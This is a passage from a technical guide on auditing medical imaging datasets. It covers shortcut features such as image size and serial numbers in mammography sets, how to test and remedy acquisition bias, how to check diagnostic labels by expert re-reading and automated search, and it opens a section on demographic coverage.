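| Dataset | Input | AUC | Result at a limit of 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KAU-BCMD, the team's own copy | Width and height | 1.000 | Fail |
| KAU-BCMD, Kaggle archive | Width and height | 0.979 | Fail |
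| KAU-BCMD, Kaggle archive, resized | Texture | 0.847 | Fail |
| CMMD, both parts | Width and height | 0.500 | Pass |
| CMMD, both parts | Texture | 0.628 | Fail |
| CMMD, both parts | Name of the part | 0.775 | Fail |
| CMMD, first part | Texture | 0.581 | Pass |
| CMMD, first part | Serial number | 0.993 | Fail |
| CBIS-DDSM | Width and height | 0.654 | Fail, but disputed |
| CBIS-DDSM | Serial number | 0.540 | Pass |
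| VinDr-Mammo, 60% of the images | Width and height | 0.573 | Pass |
| INbreast | Width and height | 0.486 | Pass |
| M-SYNTH, simulated images | Whole-image measures | 0.507 | Pass |

The team gave three reasons for setting the AUC limit at 0.60. A feature unrelated to the diagnosis should score about 0.50, and when the team repeated the near-chance tests on 20 different splits, the scores had a standard deviation of at most 0.022. The limit is therefore 4.6 standard deviations above 0.50. An AUC of 0.60 also corresponds to a fairly small effect. If the feature follows a bell curve in both classes, the two averages are 0.36 standard deviations apart. Finally, the team checked other limits. Of 24 results, 14 failed at 0.60, 16 at 0.55 and 10 at 0.70.

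The 4.6 figure offers limited reassurance because it measures only how much scores vary when the same patients are divided differently. Variation from one set of patients to another matters more in a small test set. With 15 positive and 235 negative cases, a useless feature would exceed 0.60 about one time in ten. A team can find a suitable limit for its own data by shuffling the labels among patients and repeating the test a few hundred times. If only 1% of the shuffled runs exceed 0.57, a real score of 0.60 is worth investigating. The researchers describe 0.60 as a screening rule for deciding when to investigate, not a boundary between good and bad datasets.

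**KAU-BCMD** comes from King Abdulaziz University in Saudi Arabia. Its labels are BI-RADS categories, the scale radiologists use to rate mammograms. The team compared category 1 (nothing suspicious) with categories 4 and 5 (suspected cancer). In the copy the team already held, the 1,865 category 1 images came in only three sizes, the largest 2816 × 3584 pixels. All 102 category 4 images were 578 pixels high and either 467 or 482 wide. The 24 category 5 images were all different sizes.

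Images in both groups show whole breasts, so close-ups of tumours don't explain the difference. Separate export or cropping procedures would produce this pattern, but the researchers did not see how the files were made.

The team then tested an archive from Kaggle and found the same pattern with different numbers. Its category 4 images were exactly 800 pixels wider than in the first copy. The AUC averaged 0.979 rather than 1.000 because the only four images that were 1282 pixels wide all came from one patient. Whenever that patient was in the test set, the training data had no images of that width. The nearest widths were 1267 pixels for suspicious images and 1284 for normal ones, so the classifier ranked the four images as normal. A list of sizes and their diagnoses would still have separated every image by diagnosis.

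**CMMD** has a different fault. All 5,202 of its images are 2294 × 1914 pixels, so a classifier given only width and height can only guess. The texture test scored 0.628, just above the limit, so the team examined the dataset's two parts. It dropped the second part and repeated the tests on the first, where texture scored 0.581.

That pass calls for caution because a useless feature would rarely reach 0.58 on a test set of 168 malignant and 163 benign breasts. Texture therefore probably contains some information about the diagnosis. The researchers suggest breast density as the reason but did not test this. They treat 0.58 as a baseline, so a similar score from a model is no evidence that it uses anything beyond what four texture measures can provide.

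The serial numbers then exposed the larger problem. When the team divided the first part of CMMD into ten equal groups in order of serial number, the share of malignant breasts in each was:

54%, 36%, 89%, 43%, 0%, 0%, 0%, 88%, 100%, 98%

A classifier can learn these runs easily, which is why it reached 0.993 on the test set. The dataset had passed the other tests before anyone planned this one, so a pass means only that the tests used found no fault, and others might. Checking width and height would not have revealed the fault in CMMD, and checking the name of the sub-collection would not have revealed the one in KAU-BCMD.

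**CBIS-DDSM** consists of scanned film mammograms, with one set of patients with calcifications (small calcium deposits) and another with masses. Width and height gave an average AUC over 20 splits of 0.688 for calcifications, 0.635 for masses and 0.654 for both together. But with the dataset's official training and test sets, the AUC was 0.563 for calcifications and 0.588 for masses, both below the limit. The team did not decide to rely on the averages until it had seen the results.

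The averages are probably the better evidence. The official calcification result rests on only 37 test images, because the team's copy lacked most of that test set. The averages use every image, and each of the 60 splits behind them exceeded 0.60. Combining both sets of patients under the official splits also gave 0.618, after the team removed 31 patients who appeared in both training and test data. So image size is probably associated with the diagnosis in this dataset. It is less clear whether this is a fault, because a larger image may simply show a larger breast if someone cropped the film to the breast. An auditor could reasonably keep CBIS-DDSM and report the header-only score beside any model's results.

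The remaining datasets passed, but the team ran few tests on them. It ran only the width and height test on INbreast and VinDr-Mammo. VinDr-Mammo would have failed at a limit of 0.55, and the team had downloaded only 60% of it. M-SYNTH contains simulated breasts, so it has no hospitals or patient numbers to test.

### The study's planning and interests

Toufah and colleagues wrote their plan in an internal document before testing CMMD. They did not enter it in a public registry, but they have since released it. When they wrote it, they had already tested their own copy of KAU-BCMD, and they set the 0.60 limit because of that result. They added the test of sub-collection names after discovering the problem in CMMD, and the serial number test after that.

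All three researchers work for Qanary, a company developing software for breast cancer screening. Two of them are named on a pending US patent application, filed on 17 November 2026, about checking the integrity of input data. They therefore have a commercial reason to argue that such checks matter. They no longer have the scripts that produced some of the first results, and the program they released is a reconstruction.

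These points weaken some findings more than others. Anyone can list the widths of the KAU-BCMD files or repeat the CMMD calculation from the public label file, and neither result depends on the choice of 0.60. The CBIS-DDSM verdict depends on choices the team made afterwards.

### Hiding the anatomy

Classifiers that use only file properties or four texture measures can miss subtler clues, such as the position of a marker or the shape of the image border. To look for these, the auditor can hide the part of the image that doctors use for the diagnosis and test whether a neural network still predicts the label. If it does, something else in the image must contain information about the label.

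In *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, Maguolo and Nanni (2020) trained a network to identify which dataset a chest X-ray came from with most of the lungs hidden. They used four datasets, including Cohen's COVID-19 dataset, which then had 144 images. They resized each X-ray to 360 pixels on its shorter side and covered the centre with a black square of up to 300 by 300 pixels. The network's AUC was between 0.92 and 0.999 for every pair of datasets.

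Networks trained on COVID-19 images from Cohen's dataset and other images from elsewhere could have scored well in the same way, without using the lungs. Maguolo and Nanni also trained a network to separate the COVID-19 images from those of two other datasets, then tested it on held-out COVID-19 images and a dataset left out of training. The AUC fell to between 0.36 and 0.68. The lowest score, worse than guessing, was on the dataset of children's X-rays, probably because those images looked even less like the negative examples used in training than the COVID-19 images did.

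A network's ability to recognise which dataset an image came from is only indirect evidence that it could read a diagnosis in the same way. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) tested the disease label itself. They used 93,203 X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish dataset, and computer-generated lung outlines from another team. They trained networks on whole images, on images without lungs and on images of the lungs alone. In some versions they removed only the lungs, and in others a rectangle around them. The rectangle hides the shape of the lungs, which a lung-shaped hole would still reveal, and also removes the heart, which lies between them.

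Even with the rectangle removed, networks trained and tested on such images reached an AUC of at least 0.85 for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and 0.74 for pneumonia. A simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and X-ray view scored 0.72 and 0.60. The rest of the image therefore contained more information than those three facts. Networks trained on whole images also did better on images with the lungs removed than on images showing only the lungs.

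This result doesn't prove that the networks used shortcuts. Fluid can collect outside the outline of the lungs, and an enlarged heart is visible even when the lungs are removed from the image. A network trained on images without lungs must also use whatever is left, even if it would have relied on the lungs in whole images. Testing a network trained on whole images avoids that problem but adds another, because the network was not trained on images with black areas.

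The same method gave a more reassuring result on Chákṣu, a set of 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye. Doctors diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. The networks scored 0.78 with the disc alone, 0.58 without the disc, and 0.44 when the researchers removed a whole rectangle containing it, as expected if most of the useful information is in the disc.

An auditor who tries this should hide the area with a rectangle as well as with an exact outline, and compare the score with that of a simple model that uses age, sex and view. A specialist can advise which signs of the disease might appear outside the hidden area.

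### Testing whether a network uses the shortcut

A failed test shows that a shortcut is available, but not that a network trained on the images would use it. In the header-only test by Vangala and colleagues, for example, file size and compression settings could help a network only if the pixels carried traces of them.

Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, measure the two requirements separately. Their method, G-AUDIT, calculates how strongly a feature is associated with the label, which they call utility, and how well a program can recover the feature from the image, which they call detectability. A feature needs both to be a likely shortcut. They tried it on ISIC 2019, a dataset of 25,331 skin images, after resizing and cropping all the images to the same dimensions:

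| Feature | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Original height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Original width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Patient's sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the original dimensions ranked highest, probably because they indicate the camera or clinic. The utility values look small, but the researchers added an artificial feature of similar strength to the data and estimated that a model relying on it could lose about 0.2 of AUC when the association disappeared, which is close to a worst case. The serial numbers in CMMD have very high utility but unknown detectability.

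The hip X-ray experiment went a step further and measured what happened to a network's score when the clues stopped being useful. Badgeley and colleagues used a network that had first learned from everyday photographs. It could identify the scanner with an AUC of 1.00 and fractures with 0.78. The researchers then chose test patients without fractures who resembled those with fractures in more and more respects:

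| How the researchers chose the comparison patients | AUC for fracture |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Same mix of ages and sexes | 0.76 |
| Also similar in weight, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also similar in scanner, priority and other aspects of care | 0.52 |

The last result is no better than guessing, so the network was apparently detecting which patients were likely to have a fracture rather than the fracture itself. A model given only the facts about hospital care, and no image, scored 0.89.

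The researchers repeated the test on a stronger network by Gale and colleagues, and its AUC stayed at 0.99. They had less information for matching those patients, so a shortcut could have remained, but the result is also consistent with a network that recognises fractures. Two networks for the same diagnosis can therefore respond very differently to matching, and an auditor can't predict from the dataset alone how much matching will lower a network's AUC.

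To find the clues that networks use, DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on 408 COVID-19 X-rays from Cohen's dataset and more than 100,000 pre-pandemic X-rays from a US hospital, much as other teams had. When tested on X-rays from Spain, the networks lost half of their predictive performance. The researchers then took a positive and a negative image and swapped the small letters that mark the left or right side of the body. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose for the negative image and fell for the positive one. Swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size had much less effect, so the markers influenced the prediction.

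They also checked other explanations for the loss in performance. Simpler networks lost just as much, and so did networks tested only on patients whose X-rays a radiologist judged to show signs of COVID-19. Using a dataset whose positive and negative images both came from the Valencia region of Spain did not solve the problem either, perhaps because the negative images came from one hospital and an earlier period.

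Testing at a new hospital is useful, but some shortcuts work there too. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the X-ray view almost as well in images from elsewhere. If men are more likely to have the disease at both hospitals, a model can score better at both by recognising men.

In CMMD, age alone predicts malignancy with an AUC of 0.68. Cancer becomes more common with age, so this association may accurately reflect the patients and need no correction. Toufah and colleagues report the figure but never stop a study because of it. It is a useful baseline because a model that scores 0.68 on CMMD may have learned only to estimate age from the appearance of the breast.

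### Choosing a remedy

#### Resizing

Researchers already resize images for most networks, so it is tempting to assume that this removes any problem with dimensions. KAU-BCMD is a clear counterexample. Toufah and colleagues tried three versions of the remedy and repeated the tests after each:

| Remedy | AUC, team's own copy | AUC, Kaggle archive |
|---|---|---|
| Resize all images to 224 × 224 | 0.863 | 0.847 |
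| First shrink the shorter side to 467 pixels, then resize | 0.930 | 0.853 |
| Keep only images below half a megapixel | 1.000 | 0.980 |

Shrinking a large image and a small one to the same dimensions leaves them with different amounts of fine detail and different compression traces. Keeping only the small images failed because the normal and suspicious ones still differed in size. In the team's own copy, the normal ones had about 0.48 megapixels and the suspicious ones 0.27. *Radiomics in spinal research* adds that resampling can reduce differences between scans but lowers resolution, which may also blur the signs of disease.

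More thorough preparation doesn't necessarily help either. In *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) prepared three datasets identically, cropping each image to the breast, painting the background black, turning every breast to face the same way and stretching the brightness values to a common range. A network could still identify which dataset an image came from, with an average AUC of 0.9998.

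The researchers then tried to improve a model for a Canadian screening programme by adding suspicious images from CMMD and CBIS-DDSM. On Canadian test images, the AUC fell from 0.737 to 0.644 with CMMD, 0.640 with CBIS-DDSM and 0.620 with both. At a fixed cut-off, the model detected 66% of the suspicious images before the additions and 53% to 55% afterwards.

They conclude that the model had begun to recognise sources instead of disease. That is plausible, but one of their results doesn't fit. When they tested the models on sets in which every image from CMMD or CBIS-DDSM was suspicious, the AUC was only about 0.65. A model that labelled every image from those sources as suspicious should have scored very well. The added cancers were also easier to see than those in a screening programme, which could explain part of the decline. They tested one network and kept most of it fixed, so other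 models might behave differently.

#### Matching

Matching means choosing patients so that each scanner or hospital has the same share of sick people. In the earlier example, 450 of the cancer centre's 500 scans were malignant, compared with 50 of the general hospital's 500. If we keep 50 malignant and 50 benign scans from each, the hospital no longer helps predict the label, but only 200 of the 1,000 scans remain. Badgeley and colleagues kept 411 of 5,970 X-rays for their fully matched test set.

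That loss is easier to accept in a test set than in a training set. A team can train on everything and use a matched test set to check whether the score depends on the scanner. Matching works only for recorded features, and it is impossible if a source has only sick or only healthy patients.

#### Harmonising

Harmonisation tries to remove differences between hospitals or scanners, called batch effects, while keeping the data from all of them. ComBat, a common statistical method, estimates how far each scanner shifts and stretches a measurement, then corrects for both. If a tissue measurement averages 60 at one hospital and 40 at another, and the patients are otherwise alike, shifting both averages to 50 removes the scanners' effect.

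But if all the patients at the first hospital have cancer and all those at the second are healthy, the same correction also removes any difference that the cancer caused. DeGrave and colleagues make this point about a popular group of training methods meant to keep a network from using the source of an image. These methods can't work when the source and the diagnosis always go together, because anything that predicts the diagnosis then also predicts the source.

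Simple corrections may fall short even in better-balanced data. *Image harmonization*, a review of methods for brain scans, notes that adjusting only the average for each scanner may be inadequate because batch effects are complex. It also reports that batch effects are much easier to detect than biological effects, so it is not surprising if a test still finds some after harmonisation. The remaining effects matter here if they predict the label.

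*Data from BEEx Is an Open-Source Tool That Evaluates Batch Effects* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes one of several free tools for finding batch effects. BEEx compares images from different sites by brightness, texture and how sharply brightness changes, and it works with microscope images as well as scans. In four examples it identified batch effects and confirmed that correction methods had reduced them. However, a smaller batch effect doesn't guarantee a better diagnosis at a new hospital. BEEx also compares sites rather than diagnoses, so an auditor still has to check whether the sites differ in their share of sick patients.

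*CohortFinder* uses batch effects to split images into training and test sets, and its developers report that this produces better models. The method can stop a test set from containing only one kind of image, but it does not remove any link between source and diagnosis. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* presents AutoQC, which summarises a large dataset and suggests which images a person should review.

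#### Looking for differences in sharpness and contrast

A team that has harmonised its images needs a test for any remaining differences in how they were made. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) built one for sharpness and contrast in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*. They took 46,894 normal chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, divided them at random into two groups and changed the sharpness of one group. Because the X-rays were all normal and randomly divided, a network had to use sharpness to learn to separate the groups. They trained another network in the same way for contrast.

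Before using the networks, the researchers checked them on X-rays from Henry Ford Health in Michigan, where patients with and without COVID-19 came from the same hospitals in the same months. The networks scored close to 0.5, as expected if neither sharpness nor contrast differed between the classes. When the researchers altered the sharpness or contrast of one class, the network for that property separated the classes perfectly.

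On COVIDx, a dataset assembled from several sources, the sharpness network separated the patients with COVID-19 from the others with an AUC of 0.84, and the contrast network with an AUC of 0.81. On three datasets that medical teams had collected, the networks' AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56.

#### Dropping or replacing a source

If one source causes the problem, a team can remove that source. Dropping the second part of CMMD removed 765 of 1,872 breasts, 41% of the data, but the serial numbers were still sorted. This is a reason to repeat every test after a repair, including those the dataset passed before.

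Using patients with and without the disease from the same hospitals and period is usually better than correcting a mixture of sources. Zhang and colleagues compared one network trained on COVIDx with another trained on the Henry Ford data, which had a similar number of images:

| Training data | AUC on its own test set | AUC on three other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.57 to 0.61 |
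| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.75 to 0.79 |

The datasets differ in more than sharpness and contrast, so the comparison can't show how much those two features contributed. But a team that looked only at the first column would have chosen the wrong network.

People who depend on public datasets often cannot collect new data, but they can look for a dataset that contains both groups from the same hospitals, even if it is smaller. That dataset needs the same tests, because scanner upgrades and staff changes can cause batch effects within a single hospital.

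## Checking the diagnostic labels

The checks so far do not test whether the labels are correct. A dataset without duplicates or acquisition bias can still contain images of healthy lungs labeled as pneumonia, and a model trained and tested on such labels can score well by repeating the mistakes.

### How labels go wrong

Programs that extract labels from radiology reports sometimes label a condition as present when the report describes no sign of it. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) shows a MIMIC-CXR report that ends "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia", although the program labelled the X-ray as pneumonia.

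Programs that extract labels from radiology reports can have more trouble with uncertain statements than with denials. For *BRAX, Brazilian labeled chest x-ray dataset*, two radiologists checked the extraction on 1,000 reports. The programs found 98% of the mentions of pleural effusion and 99% of the denials, but only 20% of the uncertain statements. The 20% figure is probably based on very few reports.

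Labels can also be wrong because a report doesn't mention a disease the patient still has. In ChestX-ray14, a dataset of 112,120 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, the program labelled a report "normal" if it detected no disease, according to *Enhancing diagnostic deep learning via self-supervised pretraining on large-scale, unlabeled non-medical images*. But some reports say only that nothing has changed since the last X-ray, as Oakden-Rayner (2019) points out in *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*. A patient who still has pneumonia could then get a normal label.

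Labels from a single reader depend on what that reader considers worth recording. For MURA, a dataset of arm and hand X-rays, radiologists marked each study normal or abnormal during their routine work. Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, re-read 714 studies without seeing these labels. The original radiologists had marked 92% of the studies with fractures as abnormal, but only 60% of those with degenerative joint disease. Some datasets use more than one reader per image. According to *Enhancing domain generalization in the AI-based analysis of chest radiographs*, three radiologists independently labelled each training image in the Vietnamese dataset VinDr-CXR, and five set the test labels by consensus.

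A correct diagnosis can also be a poor label for a particular image. Doctors may diagnose pneumonia partly from a fever, and a label for a whole study can end up on a front view even if only the side view shows the problem.

Datasets also divide diseases differently. ChestX-ray14 has separate categories for masses and nodules, while CheXpert has "lung lesion". Rafferty and Rajan combined all of these as "lung cancer" on a radiologist's advice, although some masses and nodules are benign. They dropped ChestX-ray14's "infiltration" as too vague. Datasets may even use the same word differently. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues note that "opacity" has different meanings in different countries. A team that combines datasets should write down how it matched each category and leave out those with no clear counterpart.

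### Re-reading a sample

The auditor should first identify the reference standard for each label, which is the evidence used to decide whether the label is right. If the standard is a biopsy, a cancer label can be right even when a radiologist sees no cancer in the image. If the labels were extracted from reports and the reports are available, the auditor can compare each label with both its report and the image to see whether an error came from the report or from the extraction.

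The next step is to draw a random sample from each class, with no more than one image per patient. At least two qualified readers label the images, using written definitions and an option for "uncertain". They should not see the original labels, the reports or each other's answers. Another, more senior reader settles disagreements.

Adding a second reader greatly improves the estimate of how many labels are wrong. Suppose 5% of a dataset's yes-or-no labels are wrong, and each reader is also wrong about 5% of images. One reader will reject 9.5% of the labels, about half of them wrongly. Two readers will both reject 4.75%, nearly all of them correctly. This assumes that the readers make independent mistakes, which is optimistic because they may miss the same faint findings.

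The number of images to re-read depends on the expected error rate, p, and the acceptable margin, d. For a 95% confidence interval:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

Estimating an error rate of about 5% to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence, requires 3.84 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.02², or about 457 images. If the readers find 23 wrong labels in that sample, the estimated error rate is 5.0%. The Wilson method, which works better than the simple formula for small percentages, gives a 95% interval of 3.4% to 7.4%. If the true rate is nearer 10%, the same margin requires 865 images.

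These numbers are for a whole dataset. Estimating the rate with the same precision within each of six classes would take about six times as many images, so most teams will have to accept wider margins for individual classes.

If the sample has the same number of images from every class, the auditor has to weight each class's error rate by its share of the dataset. Suppose a dataset has 9,000 images labelled normal and 1,000 labelled cancer, and readers check 250 of each. They find 5 wrong normal labels (2%) and 50 wrong cancer labels (20%). The error rate in the sample is 11%, but the estimate for the dataset is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20%, or 3.8%, give or take 1.6 points.

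The auditor should also report how well the readers agreed with each other. Plain agreement is misleading for rare findings, so researchers often use Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means two readers agree perfectly, and a kappa of 0 means they agree only as often as expected by chance. If each reader calls 10% of images positive, they will agree on 82% by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.5.

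### What radiologists found in chest X-ray datasets

Rafferty and Rajan asked two radiologists to review 120 images from MIMIC-CXR and 120 from CheXpert, with 20 from each of six classes. The table shows how often each reader agreed with the dataset's label:

| Label | MIMIC-CXR, reader 1 | MIMIC-CXR, reader 2 | CheXpert, reader 1 | CheXpert, reader 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No finding | 85% | 80% | 85% | 75% |
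| Enlarged heart | 80% | 95% | 50% | 65% |
| Pleural effusion | 55% | 70% | 70% | 65% |
| Pneumonia | 45% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Collapsed lung (pneumothorax) | 30% | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Lung cancer | 15% | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| All 120 images | 52% | 59% | 49% | 50% |

The sample has as many images of collapsed lungs as of normal ones, but normal images are far more common in these datasets, so the results don't mean that half of all the labels are wrong. Weighting the MIMIC-CXR results by how many images of each class Rafferty and Rajan used in their other experiments raises agreement to 69% for the first reader and 73% for the second.

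The figures for single classes are also imprecise, since an agreement of 15% means 3 images out of 20, with a confidence interval from 5% to 36%. The low agreement on lung cancer may partly reflect the new name, because a radiologist could accept that an image shows a lesion without accepting that it shows cancer. The readers also saw the dataset's label before judging it, which may have influenced them. Still, the agreement on pneumonia and collapsed lungs is low enough that these labels need checking before use in a test set.

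Oakden-Rayner had found similar problems in ChestX-ray14 six years earlier. He re-read 50 images from each class to see how many showed the finding in their label. He judged them by a permissive rule, which accepted any plausible sign, and by a stricter one close to normal clinical practice. The dataset's creators had estimated the accuracy of their text extraction on a different set of reports:

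| Label | Creators' estimate | Correct, permissive rule | Correct, clinical rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 100% | 70% | 52% |
| Partial lung collapse (atelectasis) | 99% | 80% | 50% |
| Pleural effusion | 93% | 74% | 70% |
| Pneumothorax | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Normal | 87% | 76% | 62% |
| Pneumonia | 66% | 60% | 50% |
| Emphysema | None | 14% | 10% |

Most of the images labelled as emphysema showed air trapped under the skin, which doctors call subcutaneous emphysema, and not the lung disease. The program had matched the word without distinguishing the two conditions. The high figure for pneumothorax is less reassuring than it looks, because 80% of the correctly labelled images showed a chest drain. Among images without a drain, only 60% of the labels were right.

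These percentages don't account for diseases that the labels missed. They also come from one reader, but they show how much the choice between his two rules can matter. For atelectasis, that choice alone changed the share of correct labels by 30 percentage points.

Researchers disagree about whether the programs or the reports cause most of the errors. Oakden-Rayner blamed mainly the reports, because they leave out findings that the referring doctor already knows about or doesn't need. Rafferty and Rajan checked the reports for images whose labels at least one reader had rejected. The report supported the reader in 61 of 71 cases from MIMIC-CXR and 64 of 70 from CheXpert, which suggests that the program caused most of these errors. However, their three categories for MIMIC-CXR add up to 74 cases, not 71, so the exact figures are doubtful.

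*Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (2019) measured both steps on 1,000 chest X-rays, most of which had at least one finding. It used the F1 score, which is high only if a method finds most of the positive cases and raises few false alarms. On whether an X-ray was abnormal at all, labels from the reports scored 69% against labels from the images, and the extraction program scored 83% against the reports, so the reports accounted for more of the errors than the program did.

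*Automated abnormality classification of chest radiographs using deep convolutional neural networks* reports a more favourable result, with the extracted labels matching the consensus of three radiologists on 97% of 1,344 ChestX-ray14 images. The researchers only asked whether each X-ray was normal or abnormal, which is easier than naming the disease. The easier task can't fully explain the higher agreement, since Oakden-Rayner accepted only 76% of the "normal" labels even under his permissive rule. The choice of images or the reading rules probably differed too.

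### Wrong labels and legitimate disagreement

A pneumonia label is wrong if the radiology report rules out pneumonia. But two competent radiologists can disagree about the same faint shadow, and one radiologist may change their mind. In *Inter- and Intra-Observer Agreement When Using a Diagnostic Labeling Scheme*, six radiologists labelled 100 chest X-rays on two occasions. On a kappa-like scale adjusted for rare findings, agreement between a radiologist's own two readings ranged from 0.26 to 1, depending on the label. Radiologists agreed more on broad labels that describe what is visible than on labels that interpret it.

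*Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on this problem. Two consultant radiologists labelled 650 X-rays from Cambridge without seeing the reports, and separately labelled the reports without seeing the X-rays. A senior radiologist settled their disagreements about the images.

| Finding | Kappa between readers, images | Kappa between image and report labels |
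|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 0.67 | About 0.55 |
| Consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or other material) | Not the lowest or highest | About 0.22 |

The readers' kappa for atelectasis was only 0.15 on images. On reports, their kappa was between 0.80 and 0.94 for the four findings studied most closely. Of 794 positive labels from the images, 59% were negative in the reports, and of 618 positive labels from the reports, 40% were negative in the images.

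Careless reading doesn't fully explain these mismatches. The radiologists agreed almost perfectly on which reports described consolidation, but those reports often didn't match the image labels. The doctor who wrote the report could use the patient's history to decide that a shadow was consolidation, while someone with only the image might reasonably call it an opacity, a less specific term.

Fytas and colleagues therefore conclude that the better kind of label depends on the test. Image labels suit a test of whether a model can detect what is visible in an X-ray, and report labels suit a test of whether its output matches the conclusion of a doctor who knows the patient. The choice can affect which model ranks highest. For atelectasis, the model that ranked first on the report labels came ninth on the image labels. All the readers worked at one institution, so the amount of disagreement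 may differ elsewhere.

Labels taken from a radiology report can depend on which section they come from. On 735 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, agreement between labels from the findings section, which describes the image, and labels from the impression section, which interprets it, had an average kappa of only 0.31. Teams should say which section they used.

An auditor can sort the results of a re-reading as follows:

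| Result | Suggested action |
|---|---|
| The label contradicts the report or biopsy it came from | Correct it |
| The image is the reference standard, and both readers reject the label | Correct it after the senior reader confirms |
| The readers disagree with each other | Record both answers, and report test scores with and without these images |
| The readers agree with each other, but the report used information outside the image | Keep both labels and choose the one that fits the question |

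The error rate should include only the first two groups. The third belongs in a separate figure for disagreement.

### Automated searches for wrong labels

Re-reading a sample estimates how many labels are wrong but doesn't find the wrong labels outside the sample. Confident learning, a method in the software package Cleanlab, searches the whole dataset. The team uses cross-validation, with folds split by patient, so that each image gets a prediction from a model that never trained on that patient's images. The program then calculates the model's average confidence for each class across the images given that label. If the average for pneumonia is 0.70 and an image labelled normal gets 0.85 for pneumonia, the program flags that image as a possible error.

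Other methods compare image embeddings. If an image labelled benign has an embedding close to those of images labelled malignant, its label is suspect. Conflicting labels on duplicate images are also suspect, and a duplicate search will already have found these images.

All these methods work best when wrong labels are exceptions, and they can miss a consistent mistake. A model trained on ChestX-ray14 would probably learn to label air under the skin as "emphysema". Its predictions would then match the wrong labels, and it might flag the few correct ones. The predictions of a model that relies on a shortcut will also tend to match the labels, whether or not the images support them.

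Reviewers checked the labels of all 40,000 test pages in RVL-CDIP, a dataset of scanned documents, so confident learning can be compared with a complete review. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports that 11.8% of the labels were wrong or doubtful, while confident learning estimated 2% to 6%, depending on the model. At its default settings, confident learning found less than a quarter of the wrong or doubtful labels. Flagging every page where the model disagreed with the label found 24% to 38% of them. Medical images differ from scanned documents, but a low estimate from confident learning doesn't prove that a dataset's labels are clean.

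The results on skin photographs are worse. In *CleanPatrick* (Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2025), medical crowd workers reviewed the 16,577 photographs in Fitzpatrick17k, which cover 114 diagnoses, and said whether each label was clearly wrong. The final count was 5,346 wrong labels, or 32%. When confident learning was used to rank the labels by how likely they were to be wrong, its AUC was 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. The best method, SelfClean, which uses embeddings, reached 0.58. Of the 100 images that each method ranked as most suspicious, at most 35 had wrong labels, compared with about 32 expected in a random sample of 100.

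The benchmark's answers are uncertain, which may explain part of this. Three dermatologists checked 400 of the label decisions, and they agreed with each other at only 0.42, where 1 is perfect. Their majority view matched the crowd's on 67% of the images. The sample deliberately included both doubtful and clear cases, so agreement may be higher across the whole dataset, but the 32% is still a rough figure.

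Newer methods may do better. In *Adaptive Label Error Detection*, Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) model the embeddings of each of two classes as a Gaussian distribution and flag images that fit the other class's distribution much better than their own. They report that this method found many more errors than Cleanlab on several medical datasets without more false alarms. In one example, correcting the labels and continuing training reduced test-set errors by 34%. *CleanPatrick* did not test this method, so how well it would perform on that harder dataset is unknown.

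Language models can check for extraction errors by rereading the reports. Yamagishi, Takamatsu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels*, used GPT-5.4 this way on 24,434 reports from CT-RATE, a public dataset of chest CT scans with 18 labels per report. Its output matched 96.4% of the existing labels. About a third of the disagreements were about lymphadenopathy (enlarged lymph nodes), partly because some reports mentioned small nodes without calling them abnormal. Radiologists reviewed a sample of the disagreements and agreed with GPT-5.4 on 91 of 99 lymphadenopathy labels and 72 of 97 other labels.

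This is a practical way to find a badly defined category, and it needs far less expert time than reading every report. But the radiologists judged the labels only against the reports, so the method can't find errors or omissions in the reports themselves. It also misses errors that GPT-5.4 and the original program both made.

With any of these methods, the auditor should estimate the error rate from the random sample and use the automated search only to choose further images for review. If 40% of the flagged labels are wrong, the error rate among the unflagged labels is still unknown. A person should confirm each correction, because automatically replacing labels with a model's predictions would make the dataset agree with the model.

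Some teams leave the errors in place and use training methods designed to tolerate them. Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, tested ten such methods on seven datasets. On images of nine types of tissue, they changed about half of the training labels. An ordinary network still classified 93% of the test images correctly when the wrong labels were random, but only 76% when they were plausible confusions between similar images. The best of the ten methods kept accuracy near 90% in the second case, but the methods did much worse when even more labels were wrong or when the errors were real, such as those in CheXpert. None of the methods corrects the test set, so if expert time is limited, the test labels are the ones to re-read first.

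## Measuring which patients the dataset covers

A dataset with accurate labels can still leave out many of the people a team wants to use its model on. A model's high score on images of pale skin, for instance, doesn't show how well it recognises cancer on dark skin. The auditor therefore measures demographic coverage, meaning which patient groups the dataset contains, how many patients are in each group, and how many patients have this information recorded.

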